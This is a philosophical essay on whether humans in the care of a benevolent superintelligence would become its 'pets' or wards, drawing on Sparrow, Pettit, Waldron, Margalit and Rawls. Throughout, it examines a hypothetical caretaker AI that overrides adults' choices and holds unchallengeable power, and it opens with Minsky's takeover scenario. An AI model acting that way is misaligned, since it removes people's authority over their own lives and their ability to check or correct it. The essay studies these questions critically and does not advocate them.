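# Would Humans Become the Pets of a Benevolent Superintelligence? Dignity, Status and the Wardship Objection

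## The objection and its premises

The wardship objection holds that living in the care of a vastly superior mind would give human beings a degraded status, however well they fared. People usually put this in terms of pets, a comparison that goes back at least to an article in *Life* magazine, *Shaky, the first electronic person*. In it, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, on what might follow if computers ran a nation's economy or its nuclear defences and put efficiency above ethics. Minsky said that people might never regain control and would survive "at their sufferance". He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

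Minsky was describing a catastrophe in which becoming pets was the mild outcome. Darrach also reported a different worry at Minsky's laboratory, where people expected a machine more intelligent than man to deal "a severe shock to man's sense of his own worth" even if humans kept control. The wardship objection, unlike either worry, is that people's position would be objectionable even if they were safe, comfortable and felt good about themselves.

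In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at one of the large laboratories, who saw no future for humanity other than permanent rule by an AI, benevolent if all went well, and thought this much better than everyone dying. She reports that many people in San Francisco count it among the better outcomes. This is an impression formed after three weeks of living there, not a survey, but it is evidence that some of the people building AI regard such rule as a real prospect.

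### Terms and a test case

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the definition of a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. This definition does not specify the mind's motives. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists of pleasure, satisfied desires, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, and part of the dispute over wardship depends on that disagreement.

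"Status" can mean moral status or social status, and talk of pets tends to obscure the difference. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and protections follow from that. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on the moral status of AI systems, contrasts a chair, which has no moral status, with a moral person, which has the fullest moral status and with it the privileges and protections of citizenship. People have equal standing when they all have the same moral status. A being's social status is its position in relation to others, and it shows in how they may treat it.

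A Roman slave had about the lowest social status possible but the full moral status of a person, which is why slavery wronged him. A dog plausibly has some moral status, though less than a person. So "humans would become pets" could mean that humans would matter less than they do now. It could also mean that they would matter as much as ever but hold a position unfit for beings who matter that much, which is all the objector needs to claim.

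In the caretaker case, a hypothetical superintelligence looks after everyone. It rarely misjudges what people need, and it wants them to do well for their own sakes. Everyone has food, housing and medicine. The machine also sometimes overrides people's choices for their own good, which distinguishes it from a very generous benefactor. For example, it closes the path to a man who wants to climb a sea cliff without a rope, and it gives a treatment to a woman who would refuse it out of a mistaken fear.

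These details remove the usual worries about rule by machine, that it would blunder or turn on its charges. They do not remove three complaints that people often mix up with the one about status: that such a ruler would dominate us, that it would stunt our abilities by leaving them nothing to do, and that we never consented to it. One way to find the complaint about status is to take the others away and look for a remainder. Let everyone have voted for the caretaker, and let it run excellent schools and leave people plenty of difficult work. Someone who thinks that they would be its wards even so, and that this would be bad, is making the wardship objection. (Taking away the domination is harder, and Sparrow's argument, below, shows why.)

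### Pets, zoo animals and wards

A ward is someone whose affairs the law places under another person's authority for the ward's own benefit, typically a child without parents or an adult who can no longer manage alone. Writers on AI use comparisons to wards, pets and zoo animals interchangeably, although the three conditions differ a good deal.

| | Pet | Zoo animal | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns them? | A person or household | Usually a zoo | Nobody |
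| Who controls their reproduction? | The owner, often by neutering | The zoo, through planned breeding | In principle the ward, though guardians and courts have sometimes taken control |
| May they leave? | No | No | Usually only with permission |
| Do they have a voice? | No | No | Some: a court can hear them or their representative |
| Does the condition have an intended end? | No | Rarely, when a zoo plans a release | Often: adulthood or recovery |

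The largest difference between a pet and a ward is ownership. An owner can sell a dog, whereas a guardian has to manage the ward's property for the ward and answer for the results. The caretaker as described owns nobody, so "pet" overstates the charge against it unless the caretaker is also said to breed or trade people. "Ward" may understate the charge, because children grow up, some patients recover, and a judge can remove a bad guardian in the meantime. Humans will not grow up into superintelligences, and the caretaker case includes no judge who could remove the caretaker, so the arrangement is closer to a zoo in its permanence.

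Keepers have also shaped what domesticated animals want. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) uses the way humans treat animals as a model for how a superintelligence might treat weaker minds, and proposes a "Shepherd Test". A machine that passes would recognise the ethical risks of "domesticating" humans, whether by manipulating their preferences or by restricting their autonomy, and would avoid doing so. The caretaker restricts autonomy by stipulation, so on a strict reading it fails, however kindly it closes the cliff path. The case doesn't specify whether the caretaker also manipulates people's preferences. If it did, it would be somewhat less like a guardian and more like an animal breeder.

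### The argument

The objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Humans would depend on a vastly superior mind for their conditions of life and for the reach of their choices.
2. To depend on such a mind in this way is to have the status of a ward or pet.
3. That status is a loss or a wrong apart from its effect on welfare.

Therefore there is a reason against the arrangement that no gain in welfare cancels.

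Premise 1 is true by stipulation in the caretaker case. Premise 2, the step from dependence to wardship, needs more support than it first seems to. Airline passengers depend on a pilot for their lives, and city dwellers depend on engineers whose work they cannot check, yet nobody calls them wards. If "ward" means only "someone who depends on a superior for a great deal", then premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 3 becomes doubtful, because that sort of dependence is often harmless and sometimes pleasant. If "ward" already means "someone in a degraded position", premise 3 looks plausible, but premise 2 still needs an argument. An objector who switches from the first meaning to the second has not provided one. The objector still has to identify some feature of the caretaker case, beyond dependence, that makes the position degrading.

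The objector also has to hold that wardship is bad at every level of welfare, not just that it is bad "apart from its effect on welfare." Some things are objectionable for reasons other than welfare, but only when welfare is low. Unequal rations, for example, may be unfair in a famine but of no concern at a banquet. If wardship were like that, a caretaker who provided well enough would remove the reason against it, and the conclusion would not follow.

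The conclusion is still modest, because a reason that nothing cancels may be outweighed. If you promise to help a friend move house on Saturday and the friend releases you, the reason to turn up is gone. If instead you miss the move to drive an injured neighbour to hospital, you do the right thing, but the promise still counted and you owe your friend an explanation. The objector holds that the reason against wardship is like the promise in the second case, and still counts even when it is outweighed. One can accept every premise and still choose the caretaker when the alternative is bad enough, as it was for the man whom Teslo met. But one cannot then treat the choice as involving no loss, or stop looking for an arrangement that offers the same benefits without the wardship.

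### Sparrow's argument from freedom

The philosopher Robert Sparrow built a 2023 paper, *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master*, around Minsky's remark. Sparrow grants for the sake of argument that superintelligence may arrive. He observes that most people who fear it respond by trying to make it friendly, so that it will care about human interests. He thinks that succeeding at this would not solve the main problem.

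Sparrow bases this on the theory of freedom that Philip Pettit developed from Roman republican thought. On that theory, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A slave with an indulgent master is therefore unfree even when the master doesn't interfere. Sparrow thinks a pet allowed to roam the house is unfree in the same way, and that we would be too under a benevolent superintelligence.

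One might reply that a friendly AI would interfere only in our interests, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power is compatible with freedom only if those who live under it could resist it. Another reply is that the AI could consult us and act as the executive to a human legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he argues that power must be "hostage to reason", which means that people who remain unconvinced can check it, in the last resort by overthrowing whoever holds it, and writers on superintelligence assume that nobody could overthrow one.

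The remaining reply to the objection is to guarantee that the AI will never want to act against us. This version is closest to the caretaker case, and Sparrow admits that it strains republican intuitions. He still argues that we would live at the machine's mercy, because it could harm us if it wanted to. In his view, we would be free only if it could not act against human interests. He doubts that a mind with such limits would count as an agent at all, or that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. He adds that fixing the machine's motives would also make permanent any error about what our interests are. Pettit (2026) gives him some support in *Domination and Subordination*, arguing that another agent's actual power over you is in itself a ground for complaint, however unlikely the agent is to use it.

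Sparrow finally applies Pettit's "eyeball test". Southwood (2015), in *Republican Justice*, describes it as a thought experiment in which we decide how much protection citizens need by imagining what it would take for them to look one another in the eye without having to grovel or flatter. Sparrow remarks that an AI is unlikely to have eyeballs and that looking into its cameras would reassure nobody. Sparrow argues that we could not relate to it as equals because we would not be its equals. We would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as cats and dogs work to please whoever feeds them, and we might live in fear that our good fortune would end.

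Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pet, though he insists on calling the prospect a threat rather than a promise. He concludes that if the risk of superintelligence is real, we should reconsider whether to pursue AI at all.

The eyeball test fits the caretaker case less well than Sparrow supposes. He treats it mainly as a gauge of whether people feel dominated, assuming that they usually judge their relationships correctly. For Pettit, the test is whether people have good reason for fear or deference because the other has the power to interfere with them, regardless of how they feel. A timid person can cringe before someone who has no power over her, and a brave slave can stare down his master. This correction helps Sparrow, since contented people who never think of cringing can still fail the test.

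The other, more serious difficulty is that Pettit designed the eyeball test for relations between citizens and has a separate test for rulers. This "tough-luck test" requires that people who dislike a public decision have good reason to attribute it to bad luck rather than to the authorities' ill will or indifference. They get that reason from sharing equally in a system of popular control. The caretaker has good will by stipulation, but its decisions are not subject to such a system, so it fails the test. Sparrow's conclusion about freedom therefore survives, but because popular control is missing, not directly because the caretaker is more intelligent. Southwood also notes that on Pettit's account a benign despotism could secure justice among its subjects while having no legitimacy itself. People under a caretaker might therefore be able to look one another in the eye as well as any free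 citizens ever have.

Sparrow's argument is almost entirely about freedom, and nearly every step of it would fail if humans had a dependable check on the superintelligence. About status, it asserts only that being a pet is not a status humanity should embrace and that we cannot have a relationship of equals with something that is not our equal. Republican theory alone does not establish either claim. The state is far stronger than any citizen, and so not their equal, but Pettit thinks citizens can be free under it. Southwood points out that, for Pettit, citizens have equal status among themselves because laws and norms protect enough of each person's choices. On that account, the loss of status is already included in the loss of freedom.

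The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book Pettit sets out to answer, is a better source for an independent complaint about status. Kolodny objects to subordination, or ranking beneath someone. As Pettit reports the view, a person can be subordinate by being under another's power, by having less power than others have over third parties, or by getting less regard for no good reason and so being less able to draw respect, courtesy or help. One person can dominate another without outranking them. In Pettit's example, a mugger dominates a victim for as long as the opportunity lasts without being generally powerful. On Kolodny's view, as Pettit reads it, a stronger party that refuses to exercise or endorse its power may undo the subordination, whereas domination lasts as long as the power does. The caretaker's attitude to the people in its care, which Sparrow can ignore, might therefore matter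 a great deal to a complaint about rank, although the caretaker does exercise its power each time it closes the cliff path.

### The welfarist reply

A welfarist holds that a status is bad only so far as it makes lives go worse. Slavery illustrates the force of this view, though applying it there may sound crass. Slaves held a degraded position, and they also suffered beatings, theft and the sale of their children. Everyone who hates such positions learned to do so from cases that combined low rank with suffering. Jake Zuehl, whom Pettit quotes, remarks of slavery and caste that "their wrongness is heavily overdetermined". Pettit uses the remark to explain how rival theories can claim the same examples, but it also helps the welfarist. If so many things are wrong with slavery, we cannot infer from our horror at it that rank alone is one of them. The caretaker case removes the suffering. If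 the horror persists, the welfarist will compare it to the fear of a visitor on a glass floor who knows that the floor will hold.

The welfarist can then pose a dilemma. If life as a ward is worse for the person who lives it, the loss is a loss of welfare, and it may turn out to be small when weighed against the cured diseases and extra decades of life. If it is worse for nobody, the objector is asking people to count something that harms no one against medicine and safety, and owes the parents of a sick child a better reason.

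An objector can resist the dilemma by denying that every complaint is about welfare. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary and never reveals it has wronged her, even though her life may be as good as before. Some welfarists will say that her life did get worse without her noticing, because being respected by one's friends is part of a good life. That view is reasonable, but anyone who adopts it cannot simply stipulate that people in the caretaker case fare well. They would first have to settle whether the caretaker respects those people, which the objector denies. The fair way to set up the case is to stipulate that people have good health, comfort, friendship, interesting work, satisfaction with life, and every other part of welfare that does not involve rank or respect.

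With welfare fixed in that way, we can compare a world in which a caretaker keeps people well with one in which people live equally well by managing their own affairs, using tools they understand and control. The objector needs a reason to prefer the self-governing world, and it must not restate concerns about the caretaker's unchecked power, the waste of human ability or the absence of consent. The reason must also apply to the caretaker but not to the pilot or the engineer. The welfarist cannot just repeat that everybody is well. They must explain why someone drawn to the self-governing world is mistaken, or show that the attraction comes from a fear about power that persists despite the stipulations. Even if the objector wins the comparison, the weight of the reason is still unsettled, since a consideration strong enough to break a tie between equally happy worlds might matter less than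 curing a single disease.

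## Dignity as worth, as rank and as bearing

The objector still has to supply a reason, and dignity is the obvious candidate. But people use the word for a person's worth, for high rank and for a way of carrying oneself, and a caretaker could damage one of these without affecting another.

### Worth

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant was the first major Western philosopher to put respect for persons at the centre of moral theory. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* he contrasts dignity with price. Things that serve common needs have a market price, and things that only suit somebody's taste have a "fancy price", in the translation that McManus quotes in *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity*. An equivalent could replace anything that has either kind of price, but what has dignity is above price and has no equivalent. Kant thinks that only morality,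 and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, have dignity.

Human dignity therefore does not depend on being clever. Kant says that skill at work has a market price and wit has a fancy price, so a superintelligence would outdo humans at things to which he assigns a price rather than dignity. If it were capable of morality, it would have dignity too, but this would not diminish ours.

A caretaker could still fail to respect this worth by treating people as replaceable, for example by letting a melancholy man die and raising two cheerful children in his place. *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009), describes a case in which a court applied the Kantian idea. After the attacks of September 2001, Germany passed a statute that allowed its air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The Constitutional Court held that killing the passengers would violate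 their dignity even if they were about to die anyway.

The caretaker in the test case does nothing like this, because it closes the cliff path for the sake of this particular climber. A Kantian may answer that respecting the climber as an end in himself means letting him set his own ends. That is a serious complaint, but it concerns who has the authority to decide. The climber's being beyond price doesn't settle that, since priceless things can still be locked up, as paintings are in museums. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that Kant's idea of dignity is better understood as a status than as a value, and Waldron gives a reason to care about the difference. It is fitting to protect and treasure something valuable, but to respect and defer to someone of high rank, so a caretaker could treasure people without ever deferring to them.

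Religious believers often reach a similar view of worth for a different reason. In *Human Dignity between Kitsch and Deification*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2007) describes the doctrine that God made humans in his own image as an account of reflected glory. Humans deserve respect because they resemble God, who is great, and not because they are great in themselves. If our worth comes from this resemblance, the arrival of a cleverer creature does not reduce it.

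Nobody can say exactly what our resemblance to God consists of. If it is reason and free will, as in one tradition Waldron describes, then a mind with more reason might resemble God more than we do. Pope John Paul II avoided this problem in a 1995 encyclical, which Waldron quotes, by tying human dignity to a bond with the Creator. He condemned the habit of equating dignity with the ability to communicate, because it leaves no place for the unborn, the dying or anyone "radically dependent" on others. If a dying man keeps his full worth while nurses do everything for him, people in a superintelligence's care would keep theirs too.

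Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, insists that AI must remain a tool and never become a master. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he writes that machines should not leave us "redundant, disenfranchised, or spiritually devalued". By his own beliefs, a machine could not literally devalue people spiritually, because it cannot remove the worth God gave them. But he can consistently fear that a machine would treat people as worth less than they are, or rule where it has no right to.

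Worth is a weak basis for objecting to subordination. Michael Rosen (2009), in *Replies to Jeremy Waldron*, traces a long Catholic tradition in which dignity means the value a thing has in its proper place in God's order, even if that place is low. In 1880 Pope Leo XIII wrote that a wife must obey her husband, but as a companion, so that her obedience would lack neither honour nor dignity. Someone could find the same dignity in a ward's obedience, and an objector who appeals only to intrinsic worth would have no answer.

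### Rank

Waldron thinks that human dignity is a kind of rank. In Rome *dignitas* was the honour and privilege due to an office, and English lawyers used to speak of the dignity of a king, a bishop or a doctor of the university. He hypothesizes that the modern idea of human dignity extended this older idea rather than replacing it, and that we now try to give every human being something of the standing that only nobles once had. He borrows the philosopher Gregory Vlastos's image of a caste society with a single, very high caste.

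In 1606 officers stopped the coach of Isabel, Countess of Rutland, in London, arrested her for a debt of a thousand pounds and held her for about a week until she paid. The court of Star Chamber ruled the arrest unlawful, partly because of her dignity. Creditors could have a commoner arrested for debt, but not a countess. Waldron observes that the law now gives everyone this immunity.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, expected a superintelligence to lower this rank. If AIs became more intelligent than humans, he wrote, the indignity would come from our "being relegated to an inferior place in the world". He doesn't argue for this, but the argument is easy to supply. A rank is a place in an order, and human rank has counted as high because nothing on earth stood above it. A superintelligence would put us in second place, and still greater minds would push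 us further down, even if no one harmed us.

But if rank worked like that, extending it to everyone would already have destroyed it, since nobles were high only in relation to commoners. Rosen traces this idea to W. S. Gilbert's comic opera *The Gondoliers*, where the Grand Inquisitor complains that when everybody is somebody, nobody is anybody. Rosen sides instead with Waldron, who says that high status "can be universalized and still remain high".

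The countess's case shows why they are right about a large part of rank. She would have kept her immunity from arrest even if every washerwoman in London had shared it, or if the king had created fifty duchesses above her. But each new duchess would have moved her further back in a procession. Nobility combined protections that do not depend on anyone else's position with precedence that does. Waldron concedes that some noble privileges cannot be extended to everyone, and what ordinary people have received is mostly protection. A superintelligence could take away humanity's precedence merely by existing, but it would have to act against us to take away our protections.

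People have also believed in human dignity while believing in beings far above them. In the traditional great chain of being, humans ranked above stones, plants and beasts but below angels and God. The eighth Psalm says that God made man "a little lower than the angels" and crowned him with glory and honour. The parallel with a superintelligence is limited, however, because people did not think angels managed practical matters such as everyone's medical care.

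Relying on the chain is risky for an objector. John Locke, whom Waldron quotes, argued that creatures of the same rank and faculties should live without subordination, and that we may not use one another as we use "the inferior ranks of creatures". A mind with far greater faculties could accept this and count us among the inferior ranks. Whether any being could have a higher moral status than a person is a separate question, but basing human rights on our place in an order gives the superintelligence an argument for subordinating us.

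If the rank consists in protections, people in the caretaker case would keep most of these, since nobody tortures or starves them. But they would lose one that is close to the centre of Waldron's account. He compares the modern status of a person to that of someone legally in charge of their own affairs, as opposed to a subject who needs another to speak for them. The climber and the woman who would refuse treatment are such subjects in one respect, because they no longer have the last word about their own bodies and risks.

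How the caretaker overrides people also matters. Waldron distinguishes law from herding. Law relies on people to understand norms and apply them to their own conduct, and in a dispute a court must hear their arguments and answer them in its reasons. A caretaker could rule this way by publishing a rule against climbing a cliff without a rope, hearing a climber's case for an exemption and granting it if the case was good. Or it could lock a gate whenever its sensors detected him on the path, which is closer to herding. The climber is equally safe either way. The second method is part of what people dislike in the comparison with animals, and a caretaker could stop using it and still look after people.

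Waldron also distinguishes two kinds of legal status, and the distinction separates the caretaker's charges from airline passengers. A condition-status, such as childhood, bankruptcy or insanity, attaches to a condition that anyone might be in and implies nothing about what sort of person they are. A sortal-status, such as slavery or a racial category under apartheid, fixes someone's legal position permanently by the sort of person they are. Ordinary wardship is a condition-status. But the caretaker would hold everyone as a ward for life because of the kind of mind humans have, which looks much more like a sortal-status.

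This is probably the objector's best argument from rank, but it is not a proof. Waldron defends the principle that there are no different kinds of *human* person, and the caretaker treats all humans alike. The objector still has to show that a permanent division between humans and a nonhuman mind is objectionable for the same reasons as a division among humans.

### The stature of the species

The political theorist George Kateb relies more heavily on comparison with other species. *What's So Special About Human Dignity?* (Etinson 2020) quotes his central claim that "on earth, humanity is the greatest type of being". If "greatest" means most capable, the claim would be false in the caretaker case. Kateb's defenders could restrict it to living or natural beings, but ranking first in a group that excludes the superintelligence would be of little interest.

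A better repair is to drop the claim that humanity ranks first. Human beings worked out the structure of DNA and wrote *King Lear*, and those achievements would be no less great if a machine later did better. People still admire the best chess players, though computers have been beating them since the 1990s. Kateb also separates the stature of the species from the equal status of individuals, so a person's claim to decent treatment need not weaken if humanity falls in the ranking. Humans would lose the pride of being first. Some people would feel that as a real loss, but it is hard to see who would have wronged them.

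Etinson thinks the claim was never part of human dignity. He calls it "a wonderful piece of self-flattery" and points out that nothing in the concept stops chickens from having a dignity of their own. This position is also safer for humans because it doesn't rest their claims on surpassing anyone.

### Bearing

A person with dignity in the third sense is upright and self-possessed, and doesn't grovel or break down under pressure. Waldron draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's 1976 essay "Dignity", which describes this bearing as composure and distance. The dignified person controls their feelings without being cold, and keeps a boundary that others don't cross casually. Unlike worth, which is supposed to survive whatever anyone does, bearing can be lost. Waldron mentions American courts in which defendants have worn devices that let the judge give them an electric shock if they misbehave,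 and few people could keep their composure after such a shock.

A person can lose their distance from others and still keep their composure. A friend of Rosen's, arriving for treatment at a cancer hospital, could hardly get past the photographers fighting for a picture of a dying celebrity. She shouted at them to give the woman some dignity. The celebrity may have been perfectly calm, but the photographers had still failed to keep their distance from her.

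A tactful caretaker could preserve people's composure. It could argue with the woman who fears her treatment, wait for a good moment, and let her sit up and hold the cup herself. Respecting people's distance would be harder. If it slipped the drug into her soup, she would stay serene because she would never find out, but it would have crossed the boundary. To know that she would refuse out of a mistaken fear, it would also have had to look closely into her mind. The philosopher Ian Carter has developed Kolnai's idea of distance into an objection to that kind of looking.

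### Humiliation

In *Upokorzenie*, the Polish translation of a chapter from his 1996 book *The Decent Society*, Margalit (2020) defines humiliation as any behaviour or condition that gives someone a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. A person can have that reason without feeling humiliated, just as someone walking past a loose tiger can have reason to be afraid without feeling fear.

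Steven Lukes (1997), in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, describes the three forms of humiliation in Margalit's book: treating people as if they were not human, for example as beasts or machines; acting in a way that shows or causes their loss of basic control; and casting them out of the human family. The caretaker doesn't cast anyone out, but it does take away some control, though perhaps not over most of what matters to people. Whether it treats people as beasts depends largely on whether it uses rules or gates to restrict them.

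Another of Margalit's charges fits best. He considers paternalism especially humiliating because it treats people as immature. The climber could well make this complaint, since he is a grown man who has looked at the drop and wants to climb. He judges the danger less well than a superintelligence would, but so does everyone, and being mature doesn't require judging as well as the best judge available. The caretaker's defender can answer that someone who drags a stranger out of the path of a bus isn't treating him as immature. That is true of a single rescue, but a standing policy of overriding adults throughout their lives, whatever they have shown they can handle, is much closer to what Margalit has in mind.

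Whether a well-meaning caretaker can humiliate people depends partly on how much hostile intent matters to humiliation, and philosophers disagree about this. In *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect*, Daniel Statman (2000) seeks a more psychological account of humiliation that doesn't rely on claims about a dignity all humans share. In a passage Etinson quotes, he argues that the weaker the hostile intention, the weaker the justification for feeling humiliated, and that without such an intention the feeling is often out of place. Margalit thinks people can be humiliated without anyone intending it. Etinson agrees, though he allows that intended humiliation is typically worse. A government that puts up public buildings without access for disabled people shows disregard for them even if it simply forgot, and a man who tells a female colleague a sexist joke shows her disrespect even if he doesn't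 realize it.

These examples are convincing, so the caretaker's good will is not a complete defence. Good will does remove the clearest cases, but much still depends on what counts as a "sound reason". Lukes objects that Margalit's tests work where everyone already agrees, as they do about tormenting prisoners, but give little help where people dispute what a practice means. Margalit grants that surgeons may properly treat a patient as a machine during an operation. Two people could apply his definition and get opposite results if one saw the caretaker as a surgeon and the other saw it as a jailer.

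Margalit also says that only humans can humiliate. Richard III had every reason to weep over his deformity, but none to feel humiliated by it if nature was responsible. Read strictly, this means that no machine could humiliate anyone. But Margalit exempts nature because he considers it neutral, and he notes that people who see God's hand in natural misfortune may be thinking of God as the one who humiliates. A mind that denies people an option for reasons of its own is more like that God than like a natural deformity. Humans would also have built that mind, and Margalit accepts that conditions humans bring about can humiliate.

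### Two kinds of respect

Stephen Darwall's 1977 distinction between appraisal respect and recognition respect explains why a superior mind might think little of us without doing wrong. Appraisal respect is thinking well of someone for their character or abilities, and it comes in degrees. Recognition respect is giving due weight, in how one acts, to what someone is, such as a person. A judge may find a defendant stupid and dishonest and still owe him the same fair hearing she owes any other defendant.

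A superintelligence might have an accurate and very low opinion of human arithmetic, foresight and self-control. Humans would then lack its appraisal respect, but nobody has a right to be thought cleverer than they are. The problem begins when the caretaker acts on its low opinion of the climber's judgement by taking the decision away from him. If recognition respect for an adult includes leaving him the last word about his own risks, the caretaker denies him that respect, however accurate its opinion. If recognition respect requires only that he get a hearing and that his interests count in full, a caretaker that ruled by law could give him all the respect he is due.

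### Whether "dignity" adds anything

In a 2003 editorial called "Dignity Is a Useless Concept", the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that the word means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. If she is right, the objector should stop appealing to dignity, complain only that the caretaker overrides people's choices, and let the welfarist weigh that against the benefits.

Waldron replies that Macklin and others dismiss the concept of dignity mainly because they dislike how Catholics use it in debates on abortion and stem cells. Even if so, that doesn't show that Macklin is wrong. Etinson gives a better answer by comparing two killings. In the first, two armed robbers struggle with a man called Charlie over his backpack until one of them panics and shoots him in the chest. In the second, they make Charlie kneel and shoot him from behind, as in an execution. Both killings completely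 destroy his life and autonomy, but the second is far more plainly an affront to his dignity. Etinson concludes that dignity has its own subject, which is social standing and the harm of degrading people.

The sceptic could attribute the difference to Charlie's extra seconds of terror, but the treatment of the dead is harder to explain that way. Margalit points out that we expect even an enemy's corpse to be treated better than an animal's carcass. A soldier who drags a dead enemy behind a truck causes him no pain and frustrates no choice he can still make. Yet the act looks vile even if the dead man had no family to grieve for him and had never thought about what would happen to his body.

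This defence of the word makes the objector's task harder. Etinson also describes a thief who steals a woman's bicycle from a rack, which wrongs her and violates her rights but does not obviously harm her dignity. Similarly, a caretaker that overrides the climber might wrong him without degrading him, and the objector has to show that it does both. Rosen agrees that harms to dignity are failures to express respect, but doubts that they are the most fundamental harms. He says the worst thing the Nazis did to the Jews was to murder them, not to humiliate them by herding them into cattle trucks. By that ranking, saving lives with some loss of dignity is better than letting people die with their dignity intact, although a caretaker that could save them without that loss would have no excuse for imposing it.

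## Self-respect, self-esteem and servility

A caretaker could treat people with perfect courtesy and still change how they see themselves. People who know that something wiser will correct their decisions may come to think less of those decisions, or of themselves. So the wardship objection may be about how people can regard themselves as well as how the caretaker regards them.

Self-respect is a proper regard for one's own worth and rights as a person. Self-esteem is a favourable opinion of one's own qualities, which people often form by comparing themselves with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can get it from telling jokes well, or even from successful thuggery. *Standing up for yourself (and others)* (Vasanthakumar, 2023) mentions a devoted servant who is proud of her grovelling. She may have plenty of self-esteem, but she lacks self-respect because her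 pride rests on a mistake about her worth. A ward could be like this servant, so if people under a caretaker felt good about themselves, that would not show that they had self-respect.

### What self-respect needs

The political philosopher John Rawls thought self-respect was perhaps the most important "primary good", his term for things that people want whatever else they want. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, defines it as having two parts. One is a sense of one's own worth, which includes a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out. The other is confidence in one's ability to carry out one's intentions, so far as that is within one's power. Without the conviction nothing seems worth doing, and without the confidence people lack the will to try. (Rawls calls all this "self-respect" or "self-esteem" indifferently.)

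Institutions cannot give people self-respect, but Rawls thinks they supply its social bases. These include equal rights and liberties, the means to pursue one's plans, and groups such as clubs and congregations whose members appreciate what one does. He also thinks citizens settling political questions should avoid judging the relative value of one another's ways of life.

The caretaker would weaken people's confidence when it overruled their choice of means, and their sense of worth when it rejected their plans. The woman who would refuse treatment and the caretaker both want her to be well. Overruling her about the means implies that she cannot manage her own affairs, and if this happened often she might start to believe it. The climber hasn't mistaken the means, because danger is part of what he wants. By closing the path, the caretaker judges the plan itself, which is the sort of judgement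 Rawls wants politics to avoid. Most people misjudge means more often than they seek danger, so the damage to confidence would probably be more widespread.

Help alone need not have this effect. Rawls thinks associates strengthen people's confidence by making failure less likely, and a caretaker might do the same. But if the caretaker stopped every leak, an amateur boatbuilder would never find out whether he could build a watertight boat on his own.

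According to *Rawlsian Self-Respect* (Stark 2012), most commentators think that Rawls conflates valuing one's own plans with recognising one's equal standing as a citizen. If they are right, a caretaker could leave people absorbed in their plans while teaching them that they lack equal standing. Stark defends Rawls by reading self-respect as the belief that one's contribution to a shared scheme of cooperation matters. In her example, a chef can have self-respect without thinking that cooking is better than selling houses, as long as he thinks it isn't pointless or dispensable.

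Marty has a problem if a caretaker can feed everyone without him. His friends may still want a dinner he cooked, but people have no similar reason to want an engineer to run their waterworks if the caretaker could run them better. Stark concedes that encouraging self-respect in someone with virtually nothing to offer would mean encouraging a false belief. This is a serious worry about superintelligence, but it isn't specific to wardship, because a machine that produced everything and never overrode anybody would make the engineer just as dispensable.

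Rawls believes that people choosing the principles of their society would avoid conditions that undermine self-respect "at almost any cost". This gives the objector a strong reason to oppose wardship, but perhaps not one that is independent of welfare. Rawls argues that people without self-respect sink into apathy and cynicism, and a welfarist can count apathy as a loss of welfare. A benevolent caretaker that saw people becoming apathetic would also have a reason to override their decisions less.

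### Comparison, and the case of chess

Robert Nozick thought that self-esteem rests on comparison. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he describes a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, while his neighbours can sink only one. The man thinks he is very good at it until Jerry West, a professional star, comes along. He still shoots as well as he did before, but he now has a higher standard to compare himself with. Nozick holds that there is no standard of doing something well apart from how others do it or can do it.

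He offers people some consolation. As Econlib's *Envy* summarises the argument, someone who does badly at basketball or money-making can find another respect, such as languages or looks, in which he does better. If the state equalised incomes, people would compare themselves in whatever respects remained. Nozick therefore wants a society with many different things to be good at. A superintelligence seems to take this consolation away, since it would outdo people at nearly everything that takes thought. (Looks might survive.)

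Chess is a good test of whether people lose self-esteem when machines surpass them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no human now has a realistic chance against the best programs. Players have not lost heart, which suggests that they don't measure themselves against the best player of any kind. Chess.com, where people play online, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Players train with programs but treat consulting one during a game as cheating, and they still compete to be the best human. Rawls, who uses chess to illustrate the pleasure people take in exercising complex skills, would have expected the game to survive. He thought the absolute level of achievement was irrelevant to self-respect, provided that each person belongs to some group that values their efforts.

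Popularity is an imperfect measure of how players regard themselves, because anyone who felt humiliated may have stopped playing. The Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, telling the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. So some people do compare themselves with machines, but Lee had been one of the best players alive. An ordinary club player has always known that thousands of people could beat him, and a program adds only one more opponent. Programs should therefore lower self-esteem mainly among players near the top.

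Nozick gives a reason why most people might not compare themselves with a superintelligence. He thinks people judge themselves by how they differ from one another, which is why nobody is proud of having an opposable thumb. By the same reasoning, nobody needs to be ashamed of losing to a machine that beats everyone. The blog post *Rawls, Nozick and Gore Vidal on envy* (Utopia, You Are Standing In It) adds that Nozick sees envy as local, with people envying their neighbours more than distant people who have far more.

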